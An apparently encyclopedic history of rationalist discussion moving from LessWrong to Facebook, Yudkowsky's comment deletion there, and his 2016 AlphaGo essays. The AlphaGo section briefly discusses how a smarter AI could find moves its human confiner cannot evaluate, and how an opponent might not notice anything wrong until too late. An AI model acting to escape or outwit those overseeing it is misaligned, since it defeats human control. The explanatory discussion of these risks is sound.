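# Facebook as a venue for rationalist and AI risk discussion in the mid-2010s

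## The people, the forum they left and how Facebook worked

Between about 2013 and 2018, the rationalist community held much of its written discussion on Facebook. The community grew up around the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong, and its members share an interest in clear reasoning and in AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Many of them also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Most of what they wrote on Facebook is on personal pages and in groups, and it is now hard to find.

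The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has worked on the prospect of smarter-than-human AI since about 2000. He found readers in several places before Facebook. From 2006 he wrote essays on reasoning for Overcoming Bias, where the economist Robin Hanson was the other main contributor, and in late 2008 the two debated there how abruptly AI might overtake humanity. Between February 2010 and March 2015 he published a very long serial novel online, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. Several of the larger donors to Yudkowsky's research institute first heard of it through the novel, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. By the middle of the decade his audience included AI researchers, philanthropists and many people who had discovered him through the novel.

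That institute is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose at first was to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI itself. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its aim gradually shifted to reducing the risk that somebody else builds an unfriendly one. In the mid-2010s its staff worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Opinion on that work was divided, even among its funders. The Open Philanthropy Project gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 but recorded "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to warning the public and policymakers.

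LessWrong opened in February 2009 as a public forum, with Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias (the "Sequences") as its first content. It ran on software adapted from Reddit. Anyone could register under any name, write posts, and comment on other people's, and replies could nest many levels deep. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes on a user's posts and comments added up to a score called karma. Longer essays went into a section called Main, shorter pieces into one called Discussion. In *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, Issa Rice (2017) calculated from the site's Google Analytics data that it recorded 52.2 million pageviews between its launch and January 2017. The daily figures Rice published with that post show roughly 19,000 to 30,000 pageviews a day in April 2011.

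### How LessWrong emptied

People date the decline differently because they measure different things. The charts in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* (2014) show the number of posts in the Discussion section falling from 2011. Rice's pageview figures fall from early 2012. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, many core members left around 2013 and activity was lowest in 2016 and 2017.

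LessWrong was at a low point by December 2015. In *LessWrong 2.0*, Vaniver (2015) quoted a user who had checked the site's list of top contributors for the previous 30 days. Only seven people had earned more than 100 karma, and 58 was enough to make the top fifteen. Vaniver, who had been talking to MIRI about paying for repairs, leaned towards closing the site to new posts and keeping it as an archive.

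A new team relaunched LessWrong in 2017. *Data analysis of LW* (2019), written by a member of that team, compared activity before and after the relaunch. The number of people writing posts each month had returned to about 75% of its earlier level, but commenting remained far below its old volume. The median post had grown from about 500 words to about 1,000. The median user visited on four or five days a month up to 2014, and on two or three after the relaunch.

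People who left LessWrong went to personal blogs, Tumblr, Twitter, Facebook, and private mailing lists and chat rooms. Scott Alexander, probably the forum's most popular writer after Yudkowsky, started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Others had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many rationalists shared houses, and no longer needed a website to talk to each other. One commenter on Vaniver's post had a list of half-baked ideas for LessWrong posts but never wrote them up because it was easier to raise them at a party or when roommates came downstairs.

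It is hard to say how much of the decline Facebook caused. The analyst on the relaunch team suspected, "vaguely", that the old forum had met some of the needs that Facebook and other social media later met. The lopsided recovery fits that guess, since a Facebook page handles short posts and chatty comments well. It fits equally well with people having taken their chatter to Tumblr or to the comment section of Slate Star Codex, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The timing also counts against Facebook as the main cause, because the number of posts was already dropping in 2011, before the best-known writers had left. *Wikipedia pageviews* (2017) shows that Wikipedia's traffic peaked at about the same time as LessWrong's, so part of the fall in readers may reflect a wider change in how people used the web.

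By 2015 LessWrong's owners were running it in maintenance mode and had not changed how it worked in years. In mid-2014 the moderators banned a user for mass-downvoting opponents, and by December he was apparently back under another name. A commenter on Vaniver's post noted that with Facebook nobody had to write any code, but anyone who disliked how it worked could only leave.

### A discussion on a Facebook wall

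By the middle of the decade most of these people already had a Facebook account. *Social Media Update 2016* (Greenwood, Perrin and Duggan, 2016), which surveyed 1,520 American adults in spring 2016, found that 79% of those online used Facebook and 24% used Twitter. Facebook's share was 68% of all adults, including those without internet access, and 88% of those aged 18 to 29 who were online. Of Facebook's users, 76% visited every day and 55% several times a day. These figures cover only the United States, and the rationalist community had members in many countries, but they explain why moving to Facebook took so little effort, since a writer who posted there did not have to persuade anybody to visit a new site.

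Each user had a page that Facebook had renamed the timeline, though most people still called it the wall. A post and the comments and replies under it made a thread. Posts had no title field and could be one line or several thousand words long. In 2014, when somebody proposed allowing posts of a couple of sentences in LessWrong's Discussion section, one regular objected that the page would turn into a Facebook wall, where short items scroll past so quickly that nobody bothers to write anything decent.

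Who saw a Facebook post depended on how users were connected and which audience the writer chose. Friendship was mutual and began when one person accepted another's request, and Facebook capped it at 5,000 friends. Following was one-way. A user who allowed it could have any number of followers, who saw only what that user made public. Writers could show each post to everyone, friends, a hand-picked list or only themselves, and could change the audience later. Comments had the same audience as the post, so someone who wrote a long, careful reply under a friend's post did not control who could read it.

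Most people read posts in their news feed rather than by visiting the writer's wall. The feed combined posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages into a single stream. Facebook's software ranked them, favouring posts that were recent, came from people the user often responded to, and were already drawing likes and comments. A lively argument could therefore stay near the top of many feeds for a day or two. After that it sank, and a reader who had missed it had to scroll back through the writer's wall to find it.

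Facebook comments were fairly flat. In 2013 Facebook began letting people reply to a particular comment, but only one level deep, so a long exchange between two people appeared in a single column with everyone else's interjections in between. Once a thread grew long, Facebook hid most of it, and readers had to click repeatedly to load the rest. Facebook had no downvote. Likes showed names, so writers could see exactly who had approved, which many people find more rewarding than a score from strangers.

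The owner of a Facebook wall could delete any comment on it and permanently block the commenter. This is author moderation, in which the writer of a post, rather than a site moderator, decides who may comment on it. Yudkowsky cared a great deal about this, and he was not alone in wanting it. The commenter with the half-baked ideas listed norms that a new LessWrong might adopt, including one-paragraph posts and some power for writers to veto comments and commenters, both of which Facebook already offered.

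Facebook also required people to use the names they went by in daily life. Someone who analysed LessWrong's decline on the forum might do so under a username such as Vaniver or qsz, but on Facebook they appeared under a legal or everyday name, beside a photograph and often an employer. This discouraged some bad behaviour and presumably some candour as well.

Besides walls, Facebook had groups, which were shared pages run by administrators. Anyone could read the posts in a public group. In other groups, only members could read them, and an administrator or existing member had to let new members in. Some of these groups did not appear in Facebook's search. Unlike a wall, a group could continue after any one person lost interest in it, but its administrators had the same power to delete as a wall's owner.

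### Four tests for a thread

A written argument is generally useful to people who were not there when it happened only if readers can find it by searching, it still exists years later, other people can link to it and quote it, and someone outside the writer's network can read it and answer.

| Test | Post on LessWrong | Post on a Facebook wall |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it by search | Search engines cover the post and its comments, and the title helps | Search engines cover little of it, and there is no title to search for |
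| Survival | The site keeps it, and outsiders can easily copy it | It lasts as long as the owner keeps the post and the account |
| Linking and quoting | A stable link opens the same page for every reader | A link exists, but what it opens depends on who clicks and on the current audience setting |
| Reading and answering from outside | Anyone can read; a free account under any name is enough to answer | Anyone can read a public post; answering takes an account in one's own name and the owner's tolerance |

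LessWrong had a larger advantage in search than its own users realised. The most viewed page in Rice's data is a post called "Don't Get Offended", with 681,000 pageviews, though it had received only 32 votes from LessWrong's readers and the editors had never promoted it. Kaj Sotala, who had supplied the traffic data, was surprised to see it at the top. Another commenter pointed out that it ranked high on Google for the phrase in its title, so strangers who searched for those words found LessWrong. Facebook wall posts could not reach strangers this way. Facebook's own search did not cover the text of all public posts until late 2015, and it was poor at finding an argument if the user did not remember who had made it or when.

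LessWrong has preserved its discussions well, though not perfectly. When it opened, its administrators carried over the old posts from Overcoming Bias with their comments, so some comments predate the site. The plan to shut it down in 2015 would have left everything readable. In 2010 Yudkowsky removed a post by a user called Roko about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it, but the post survives because readers had made copies. On Facebook, discussions could be lost through ordinary use. Deleting a post deleted every comment under it, and when commenters closed their accounts, their side of an argument disappeared. Copies were also scarcer because Facebook restricted automated copying.

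Facebook posts were harder to refer to than LessWrong posts because they had no titles. Every LessWrong post had a short code in its address, and the address kept working when the author changed the title. "How to Be Happy" was originally called "The Science of Happiness", and links to either version reached it. The address of a Facebook post contained a long number. Timelines Wiki's history of the community lists what happened among rationalists on Tumblr as one of the topics it still lacked. Its only pointer to an answer is a Facebook link made up of the writer Julia Galef's name and a 17-digit number. A reader cannot tell from the link what the post was about, or what to search for if the link stops working.

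About a fifth of online Americans had no Facebook account in 2016, according to Greenwood and colleagues, and some rationalists had none either. One of them, a LessWrong user called kilobug who had gone to several of the community's meetups in Paris, wrote under Vaniver's post that he would not consider joining, because he objected to Facebook's surveillance and to replacing the open web with a company's property. People who did have accounts still had to know where to look. A wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum about where LessWrong's users had gone has lists for blogs, Twitter and Tumblr, but under Facebook it has a note that nobody has made a comprehensive list, and a link to Yudkowsky.

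## Why Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook and how he ran his page

Yudkowsky stopped posting on LessWrong abruptly, in September 2013. Issa Rice, who also analysed the forum's traffic, compiled the dates under the username riceissa, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*. The list leaves out the Sequences. Counted by year, it gives these totals:

| Year | Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong |
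|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 |
| 2011 | 12 |
| 2012 | 29 |
| 2013 | 21, the last on 16 September |
| 2014 | 0 |
| 2015 | 0 |
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7, all in October and November |
| 2018 | 10, up to 12 December |

He stopped posting on the forum abruptly. Of his 29 posts in 2012, 20 date from the last three months, when he was writing a series of essays on truth, causation and logic. In the first half of 2013 he was still posting his AI work there, including a report on how fast a self-improving AI might gain in ability and a paper on how an AI could rewrite itself and still trust the result. Readers still liked his posts. His last one before the gap, about cooperating with people who have a different idea of fairness, has a score of 46, above his median of 39 for that year.

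Yudkowsky posted almost nothing on LessWrong for more than 33 months. His two posts from 2016 were a trimmed version of an old essay on consciousness and a decision theory puzzle that LessWrong later imported from a separate forum for technical research. He didn't properly return until October 2017, as the site's relaunch was getting under way.

Rice's list covers posts but not comments, so it can't show when Yudkowsky stopped reading the forum or answering people there. It also can't show when he began to use Facebook seriously. In these years he was still finishing his Harry Potter novel, and he later wrote many pages on AI alignment for a website called Arbital. The people left on LessWrong knew where he had gone. In one of the forum's weekly open threads, a user explained that Yudkowsky now put out his current work in open Facebook discussions. The user understood why but found it sad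 for the "identity-paranoid" and the nostalgic who had stayed behind.

### What he posted there

Nobody seems to have made a list of Yudkowsky's Facebook posts to compare with Rice's, so it is unknown how often he posted. The posts that survive best are those that someone copied to a public site, including his 2016 essays on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and three posts he cross-posted to LessWrong in 2018.

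The longest of the three, "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", is several thousand words long. In it, Yudkowsky argues that a society depends on people treating ordinary arguments and laws like steps in a mathematical proof, which must be valid whether or not one likes where the proof is going. In "Is Clickbait Destroying Our General Intelligence?", which is shorter, he worries that competition for attention online is wearing away habits of thought that people used to pick up from books. In "On Doing the Improbable", which is a few hundred words long, he observes that most people need far more confidence in a project than he does before they will stick to it.

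These three posts have scores of 163, 115 and 108 on LessWrong, in the middle of the range for his posts that year. So LessWrong's readers liked at least some of what he wrote for Facebook as much as what he published elsewhere. But he chose which posts to copy, and presumably chose the good ones.

His other reasons are harder to reconstruct. Before the gap he had also used LessWrong to ask for a Latin translator and an illustrator, to collect "interesting invertible facts", and to ask the charity evaluator GiveWell how giving cash to poor households does good. Those four posts scored between 13 and 19. Rice's list has almost no small posts like these after the gap, and a Facebook wall was the obvious place for them. Commentary on the news was also a poor fit for LessWrong. In October 2017 his posts on Catalonia and on central banks scored 33 and 37, while his two posts on AI that month scored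 249 and 262.

Even copies of the essays usually included only Yudkowsky's text. The comments stayed on Facebook, and LessWrong's readers started a new discussion.

### His reasons

Most of what is known about Yudkowsky's reasons for writing on Facebook comes from other people. In a 2015 LessWrong discussion, one user doubted that criticism had driven away anybody valuable. Someone replied that they vaguely remembered Yudkowsky explaining that writers on LessWrong got dragged into "endless point-scoring arguments with dedicated forum arguers", whereas on Facebook he could block people who were too tiresome to engage with. Another user, who admitted to having a limited understanding of the matter, thought Yudkowsky basically liked having control, and didn't object to him having it on his own page.

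Yudkowsky gave his reasons for moving to Facebook in at least one written comment. A participant linked to it in 2018, during an argument over whether he should have kept a blog instead. The replies discuss the comment without quoting it, and they disagree about how to interpret it. Said Achmiz, a frequent LessWrong commenter and a critic of the move, concluded from it that Yudkowsky had never thought seriously about the alternatives. Another reader concluded that Yudkowsky just wanted something very different from what Achmiz wanted.

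Better evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who led LessWrong's relaunch and had negotiated with Yudkowsky about coming back. In the comments on *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018), Habryka said that Yudkowsky was only happy to cross-post his writing if he could delete comments on it, and that he had specifically requested a way to delete them without leaving a trace. This closely matches the recollections from 2015.

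One of LessWrong's moderators, who said this was partly guesswork, thought Yudkowsky wanted to delete comments that pulled a discussion away from its subject and into questions of status and allegiance, which were not the comments other authors complained about. Such a comment might look harmless to most readers, but it would make the thread worse, and replying would only derail it further. If this is right, a rule against rudeness would not have helped him much, because abuse was not his main problem.

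Some years later, a LessWrong user pointed out that Yudkowsky now seemed to spend more time on Twitter than on Facebook, although the discussion under his posts there was worse or absent. The user took this as a reason to distrust the relaunch team's account of what he wanted. Twitter lets a writer block people but not delete their replies, so control over comments can't have been the whole attraction of Facebook, and the size of the audience must have mattered too. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who has given up on good discussion may not much care how bad the replies are if he doesn't have to read them.

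### Deleting and blocking

On his own wall, Yudkowsky could remove a comment by opening a small menu beside it and choosing to delete it. The comment vanished for every reader, together with any replies under it. Facebook left no marker in its place and sent the commenter no notice. Someone who had spent an hour on a reply and kept no copy lost the text. (When the relaunched LessWrong gave authors a delete button in 2018, it automatically sent the text back to the person who had written it.)

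Blocking applied to a person rather than a single comment. It ended any friendship between the two accounts and hid each from the other. While logged in, a blocked user could no longer see Yudkowsky's wall, including his public posts, or comment on anything new he wrote. Facebook did not notify anyone of the block. The blocked person usually worked it out when the page stopped loading, but other readers could not tell a blocked commenter from one who had lost interest.

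Facebook showed readers no log of either act and no count of deleted comments, and it did not ask the owner of a wall for a reason.

The reports of how he used these powers are brief but broadly consistent. One participant in the 2015 discussion wrote that he occasionally banned people who posted "really low quality content", both from his own feed and from the LessWrong Facebook group. The moderator who speculated about his motives in 2018 described Yudkowsky's wall as a place where he deleted things that annoyed him. These policies differ slightly, since a comment can be annoying but correct. Neither person gave a number or an example, which would have been hard to do without a log to consult.

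The Facebook group carried LessWrong's name and wasn't Yudkowsky's own in the way his wall was, but his bans there don't seem to have caused much trouble. The user who mentioned them said Yudkowsky would face a storm of criticism if he banned somebody on LessWrong itself.

### Why the same acts caused trouble on LessWrong

Yudkowsky had already been through one such controversy. In July 2010 he told Roko that his post about a future AI that would punish people, which became known as Roko's basilisk, was dangerous and should never have been published. He then deleted the post and its comments. Many users were angrier about the deletion than they were worried by the idea, and the argument over whether he had been right to delete it went on for years.

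Some of the protest was extreme. *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* describes a user who had threatened to increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, by 0.0001% for every act of censorship on LessWrong. Seven weeks later Yudkowsky deleted a post, and the user reported carrying out the threat within 20 minutes. Accused of blackmail, the user replied that the threat was more like a law, which changes people's behaviour by penalising it. Many other readers voted the user down. A calmer participant in the arguments of that period offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, excluding things like spam and threats, but somebody objected that the bet would create perverse incentives.

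By the end of 2012, deletion on LessWrong had become a formal process. On 23 December Yudkowsky announced a rule against posts about hypothetical violence towards identifiable people. Three days later he posted *Meta deletion policy*. A commenter there asked him to link the policy from the forum's wiki, and from the main site if possible, arguing that official policies had to be easy to find. A link was then added to the wiki's sidebar. In February 2013 he started an "uncensored thread" for LessWrong's users on Reddit, which got a score of 60, more than the two deletion posts combined. Seven months later he stopped posting on the forum.

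He wrote 18 more posts after the Reddit thread, so the episode did not simply drive him out. But it shows how much work deletion took on a shared site. He needed a rule, then a published policy, then somewhere else for people to say what the policy forbade, and he still had to defend himself in the comments.

LessWrong's users also objected to author moderation in principle. While the forum was still on its old software, somebody who spoke for its owners suggested letting all authors delete replies to their own posts. They said that Facebook already allowed this and that it wasn't a problem in practice except for trolls, but that there was no money to build the feature. One user replied that it was a terrible idea because people already tried to bully others out of disagreeing with them, and a delete button would reward them for it. The user added that readers who expected an author to abuse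 the power should downvote every comment in the thread.

LessWrong's ties to MIRI added to Yudkowsky's difficulties because, as a participant in the 2015 discussion pointed out, any controversial decision by a moderator reflected badly on the institute. Another user had proposed a panel of about ten censors, who would issue public warnings and ban a person once enough of them agreed, on the theory that a decision by three moderators would be easier to defend than a decision by one. The first user thought this would not solve the problem, because deleting Roko's post would have been no more defensible if three people had decided to do it, and suggested cutting the forum's ties to MIRI instead.

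Facebook solved the problem without anyone having to settle the principle. The moderator quoted earlier thought Yudkowsky got fewer complaints there because the page was clearly his own and he was not setting norms for everyone else. People generally accept that someone can remove others from his own page, but they are much less willing to accept it from the founder of a shared forum.

### Whether it was worth it

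The benefit was that Yudkowsky kept writing in public. One LessWrong user defended this trade-off in 2018, saying he valued Yudkowsky's writing more than a culture of unfettered criticism. There is also some evidence that strict moderation improves Facebook threads. Another rationalist, who made all their posts public, reported very good conversations under them and credited this partly to aggressively deleting unproductive comments, which they seldom had to do.

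Readers couldn't tell what was missing. On LessWrong, anyone can still read and judge a bad objection with a score of minus ten. Under one of Yudkowsky's Facebook posts, a run of friendly comments might mean that nobody had a good reply, or that he had removed one because he found it tiresome. One critic of author moderation, commenting on *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, argued that it requires too much rationality of writers, who have to judge their critics when they are most likely to be biased and can silence the most effective ones. The critic added that a ban discourages other people from objecting and makes the remaining criticism harder to find.

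A defender of bans answered that a banned critic can always write a separate post, which will probably do more good than a comment buried in a thread. This is a fair answer on LessWrong, where much the same readers will see the new post. It works badly on Facebook, because a critic whom Yudkowsky had blocked would have to log out to read the essay and could respond on their own wall, where mostly their friends would see it.

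Yudkowsky could have had most of the control without all of the secrecy. Scott Alexander also ran Slate Star Codex as his personal domain and banned people as he saw fit, but he kept a public register of bans and marked each warning in red in the thread where it occurred. Facebook had no such feature, though Yudkowsky could have posted a list himself. He may not have wanted one, since he later asked LessWrong for deletion without a trace. Other LessWrong users recommended a private "ignore" button, which would have let him avoid reading the comments while leaving them up for everyone else. If the moderator was right about what bothered him, that would not have been enough, because other people would have kept replying to the comment and the thread would still have gotten worse.

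Achmiz thought Yudkowsky's writing had got worse for lack of criticism, and that anyone could see this by comparing his writing in 2018 with his writing ten years earlier, when harsh comments appeared under his posts and he answered many of them. Another user agreed that the typical Facebook post was less impressive than the typical essay in the Sequences, but thought this was because Yudkowsky had used up his best ideas first and few writers match their greatest work. The second explanation seems likelier to account for most of the difference, since it would apply to almost any writer after ten years, wherever he published. Lack of criticism may still have contributed, but the comments that might help settle the question have been deleted.

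## Yudkowsky's 2016 essays on AlphaGo

Yudkowsky wrote the first of his two Facebook essays on AlphaGo on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced that the program had beaten the European Go champion. He wrote the second in March, during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in history. In both essays he made claims about where AI was heading, and ten years later there is enough evidence to check some of them.

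In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. Computers played it badly for decades. A chess program can look many moves ahead and score each position with a formula that counts pieces, but Go offers far more moves per turn, and no simple count shows who is ahead. For about ten years before AlphaGo, the best programs had relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many random games from it and runs more games for the moves that do well. These programs reached the level of a strong amateur.

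DeepMind, a London company that Google owned, added neural networks to the search. It trained one network to suggest moves, first on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and then by having it play against itself. It trained another to estimate which side would win from a given position. The combined program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, and in October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. DeepMind did not announce the match until January. In the announcement, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) placed Go in a line of games that computers had already mastered, from noughts and crosses in 1952 to chess in 1997.

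### The January post

Yudkowsky began by saying that people sometimes asked him which events would be a sign that little time remained before very powerful AI. He warned that nonprofessionals can easily be alarmed by the wrong things. He considered AlphaGo such a sign, unlike robotic cars or Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He then quoted DeepMind's summary of its results and repeated the 5-0 score in capital letters.

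Part of his reason was that, by his estimate, the result came at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. This agrees with what specialists had expected. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had worked on Go programs for years, guessed that a machine would need maybe ten more years to beat top players without a head start. Yudkowsky added that he had already named this kind of result, a neural network playing Go far above trend, as a warning sign in private conversation, though readers had only his word for this.

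His main reason was how the program worked. Deep Blue won by a kind of search that suits chess, and Nielsen (2016) pointed out in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that its technology turned out to be useful for little else. That kind of search works poorly for Go. Human masters play Go largely by intuition, and since nobody's brain evolved to play it, Yudkowsky took their skill as evidence that the human cortex's learning method generalises well to new problems. Now an artificial network had learned to do something similar. An earlier DeepMind program had used a single network design to learn dozens of old Atari video games. He saw both results as real signs that artificial networks might be starting to generalise as the cortex does.

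Yudkowsky didn't think deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was necessarily the method that would produce human-level AI. He was alarmed by the hint that human intelligence "is not that complicated" and that existing algorithms had already touched on its foundations. If so, there was less left to discover than most people assumed. He also thought the result refuted the idea that progress always follows a smooth exponential curve, though he said that idea had already seemed obviously false to him.

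He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machine programming ability. It wouldn't have to reach human level, but it would let programs do things people had considered impossibly difficult for AI. He ended with a jibe at everyone who had looked at the alignment problem in 2005 and decided they had until 2050 to start worrying, saying he hoped they had enjoyed whatever they did with the resources they saved.

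The most developed objection appeared in a LessWrong thread called *AlphaGo*, where a commenter said the argument proved too much. When programs first beat professionals at checkers and chess, people could equally have called large-scale search the foundation of intelligence and the rest mere engineering. When tree search brought Go programs up to the level of good amateurs, someone could have argued that reaching professional level should be easy, since professionals have the same kind of cortex as amateurs. The commenter added that board games are a small and odd part of what people do. Humans can learn from a single example or in surroundings that keep changing, and in 2016 nobody knew how to make neural networks do this without extensive engineering for each task.

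Someone replied that the brain solves vision and most other problems with the same circuitry, so a network design that can handle both vision and Go should handle many other problems too. The critic answered that a laptop also runs spreadsheets and video games on the same circuitry, and that this doesn't show how hard either program is to write. Another participant thought success at Go was no more informative than neural networks' success at recognising photographs in 2012, since AlphaGo matched positions to good moves much as those networks matched pictures to dog breeds.

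John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, thought some of the public reaction was "giddy overstatement". In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, he noted that tree search was already known to work unusually well in Go, so it was unclear whether the method would extend to board games where it worked less well. Within three years DeepMind had a single program, AlphaZero, that taught itself chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. This answered the doubt about other board games, but not the wider doubt about problems that aren't board games.

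### Winning by half a point

Yudkowsky wrote the second post after AlphaGo won game 2 of its five-game match against Lee, and posted it while the program was winning game 3. Professionals following the match had been struggling to understand it. In game 2 AlphaGo played a move so contrary to established practice that some people thought it must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It’s not a human move*. Some analysts had also thought Lee was doing well in games he eventually lost, and believed those games had turned against him late.

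In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) suspected that the flow of play had never shifted. AlphaGo chose moves for their probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so Lee's chances could have been falling steadily while the board looked even.

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. Move A gives a 90% chance of winning, always by half a point. Move B gives an 80% chance of winning, always by fifteen points. Any loss is by five points. Over a hundred games, A would gain 45 points from its 90 wins and lose 50 in its 10 losses, for a total of minus 5. B would gain 1,200 points from its 80 wins and lose 100 in its 20 losses, for a total of plus 1,100. Someone judging by the score would think B was much stronger, but it loses twice as often. AlphaGo would play A every time, and to a spectator it would seem to throw away a comfortable lead.

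Yudkowsky used the match to illustrate several concepts from his work on AI alignment. The first was *edge instantiation*, the idea that the best strategy for achieving a goal often lies at an extreme of the range of options and may lack features that people think of as part of any normal solution. Human players who want to win build up a visible lead. Move A gives up the lead and wins by the smallest possible margin, because the lead was only a means of winning.

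An *unforeseen maximum* is a mistake in the observer's forecast. People expected a strong program to gain territory early because that seemed the obvious way to secure a win. But AlphaGo wasn't given the goal of gaining territory, and the best way to achieve its actual goal was one they hadn't considered. This is harmless in a game, but it matters for alignment because designers usually have some idea of how an AI will pursue a goal, and may approve the goal based on that idea.

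### Why the professionals shouldn't have seen mistakes

Yudkowsky explained the concept of *instrumental efficiency* at greatest length, and it is also the one most directly tested by later evidence. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict any systematic way in which its choices fall short of its goal. An efficient agent can still play imperfectly. Yudkowsky compared efficiency to that of share prices, which are often wrong, though an ordinary investor can't tell in which direction.

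Yudkowsky wrote, "The human pros thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. Ha ha." Suppose a professional estimates that move A wins 70% of the time and move B 80%, and AlphaGo plays A. If AlphaGo is efficient relative to the professional, the professional should conclude that A is better than it looked or that B is worse.

Yudkowsky drew a rule for prediction from this. People could describe early chess programs almost psychologically, by saying that one moved its queen too much or didn't understand the centre. As the programs improved, such descriptions stopped helping people predict their moves. A human might as well imagine a time machine that checks the future and returns a move that leads to a win. He recommended thinking the same way about a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, by ignoring its personality and asking which action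 would produce the most paperclips. Even then, nobody could be confident of its exact next move, because a person who could predict every move of a better player would play just as well.

*Cognitive uncontainability* is about the limits of the observer's search. AlphaGo considered more possibilities than a human has time for, so it often played moves that the professionals had not evaluated. In the strong form of the concept, people can't recognise the value of a move even after seeing it. Yudkowsky imagined somebody in the 11th century looking for ways to cool a house. This person might see the point of evaporating water, by analogy with sweat, but would dismiss a diagram of an air conditioner as nonsense because they didn't know how pressure relates to heat. Go has simple rules that everybody knows, and he expected this to happen much more in domains that people understand poorly, such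 as the mind of a person whose job is to keep an AI confined.

Yudkowsky also noticed how late the professionals realised that Lee was losing. He said AlphaGo wasn't hiding its strength, since it had probably been trained only against copies of itself and had no model of human opponents. But he called their late realisation an accidental illustration of a point about AI risk, that someone facing a smarter opponent may not know anything is wrong until the end.

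### One company with a big insight

The last part of the post returned to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued for local capability gain, in which one project with a key insight could pull far ahead of all others. Hanson expected progress to be broadly shared, with many firms trading specialised components. Yudkowsky thought everything about AlphaGo fitted his view. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs and had used few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It reused the well-known technique of tree search and built most of the rest from scratch.

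AlphaGo's rapid improvement also impressed Yudkowsky. The version that beat Fan Hui in October would probably not have beaten Lee, but five months later an improved version was beating him. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky tweeted that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to Mars being overpopulated.

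During the same match, a commenter in LessWrong's thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* drew almost the opposite lesson. The commenter now saw AI research as more incremental and predictable than the community had thought, and believed a sudden takeoff from someone's garage probably wasn't the main danger. Another commenter recalled thinking that Yudkowsky had been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach.

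These views are less opposed than they sound. DeepMind had Google's money and computers behind it, so its success is evidence against a small team in a garage pulling ahead, but it leaves open whether one large company could outrun the rest. The later history of Go is mixed on that question. Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, then beat ELF OpenGo after a fairly modest amount of training. DeepMind had jumped ahead as Yudkowsky described, but others caught up within a few years. Yudkowsky had noted that DeepMind published its method because the world wasn't at stake. Go therefore doesn't show what happens when the leader keeps its method secret, which is the case that matters most for AI risk.

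### Game 4

Lee won the fourth game, in which AlphaGo played strangely. Yudkowsky put a note at the top of his post saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated it, and wrote an addendum at the end. He now thought that AlphaGo's habit of playing apparently even games might be a quirk of tree search rather than a sign of superior play. He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", not just slightly better than Lee. Some of its moves looked stupid because humans couldn't understand them, but a few really were stupid. MIRI had not thought much about this kind of AI, partly because he had found nothing general to say about it.

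Yudkowsky also coined the term "Kasparov Window" in the note for the period in which a machine is superhuman in some respects but still flawed enough for a person to study it, find a weakness and sometimes win. He admitted that the window might be wider than he had thought. He withdrew nothing he had said about chess, because chess programs had passed through the window years earlier.

One critic called "superhuman with bugs" nonsense, arguing that a bug would mean the algorithm wasn't doing what its designers intended, which was very unlikely. In the critic's view, Lee had played better in that game and reached a winning position, and everyone then saw that this kind of algorithm handles losing positions badly. The critic therefore took the loss at face value, as a sign that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee but not a lot better.

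AlphaGo won the fifth game and the match, 4-1. That score can't settle the argument, because a player who wins 65% of games against an opponent will win a five-game match by exactly 4-1 about 31% of the time, and a player who wins 95% will do so about 20% of the time.

Later results favour the critic on the size of the lead. About a year later AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat the version Lee had faced by 100 games to nil, so that version was far from the best possible play. In 2020 KataGo's creator thought his program was very likely much stronger than that version too. Yet in 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the leading human player, beat KataGo 2-1 with a head start of only two stones, apparently without using any trick. If the best human is about two stones behind KataGo, a much weaker program can't have been very far ahead of Lee. Three games are limited evidence, and Shin may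 be better than Lee was, but Yudkowsky's suggestion that AlphaGo might have won even after giving Lee a one-stone start now looks doubtful.

### Superhuman programs that lose to bad players

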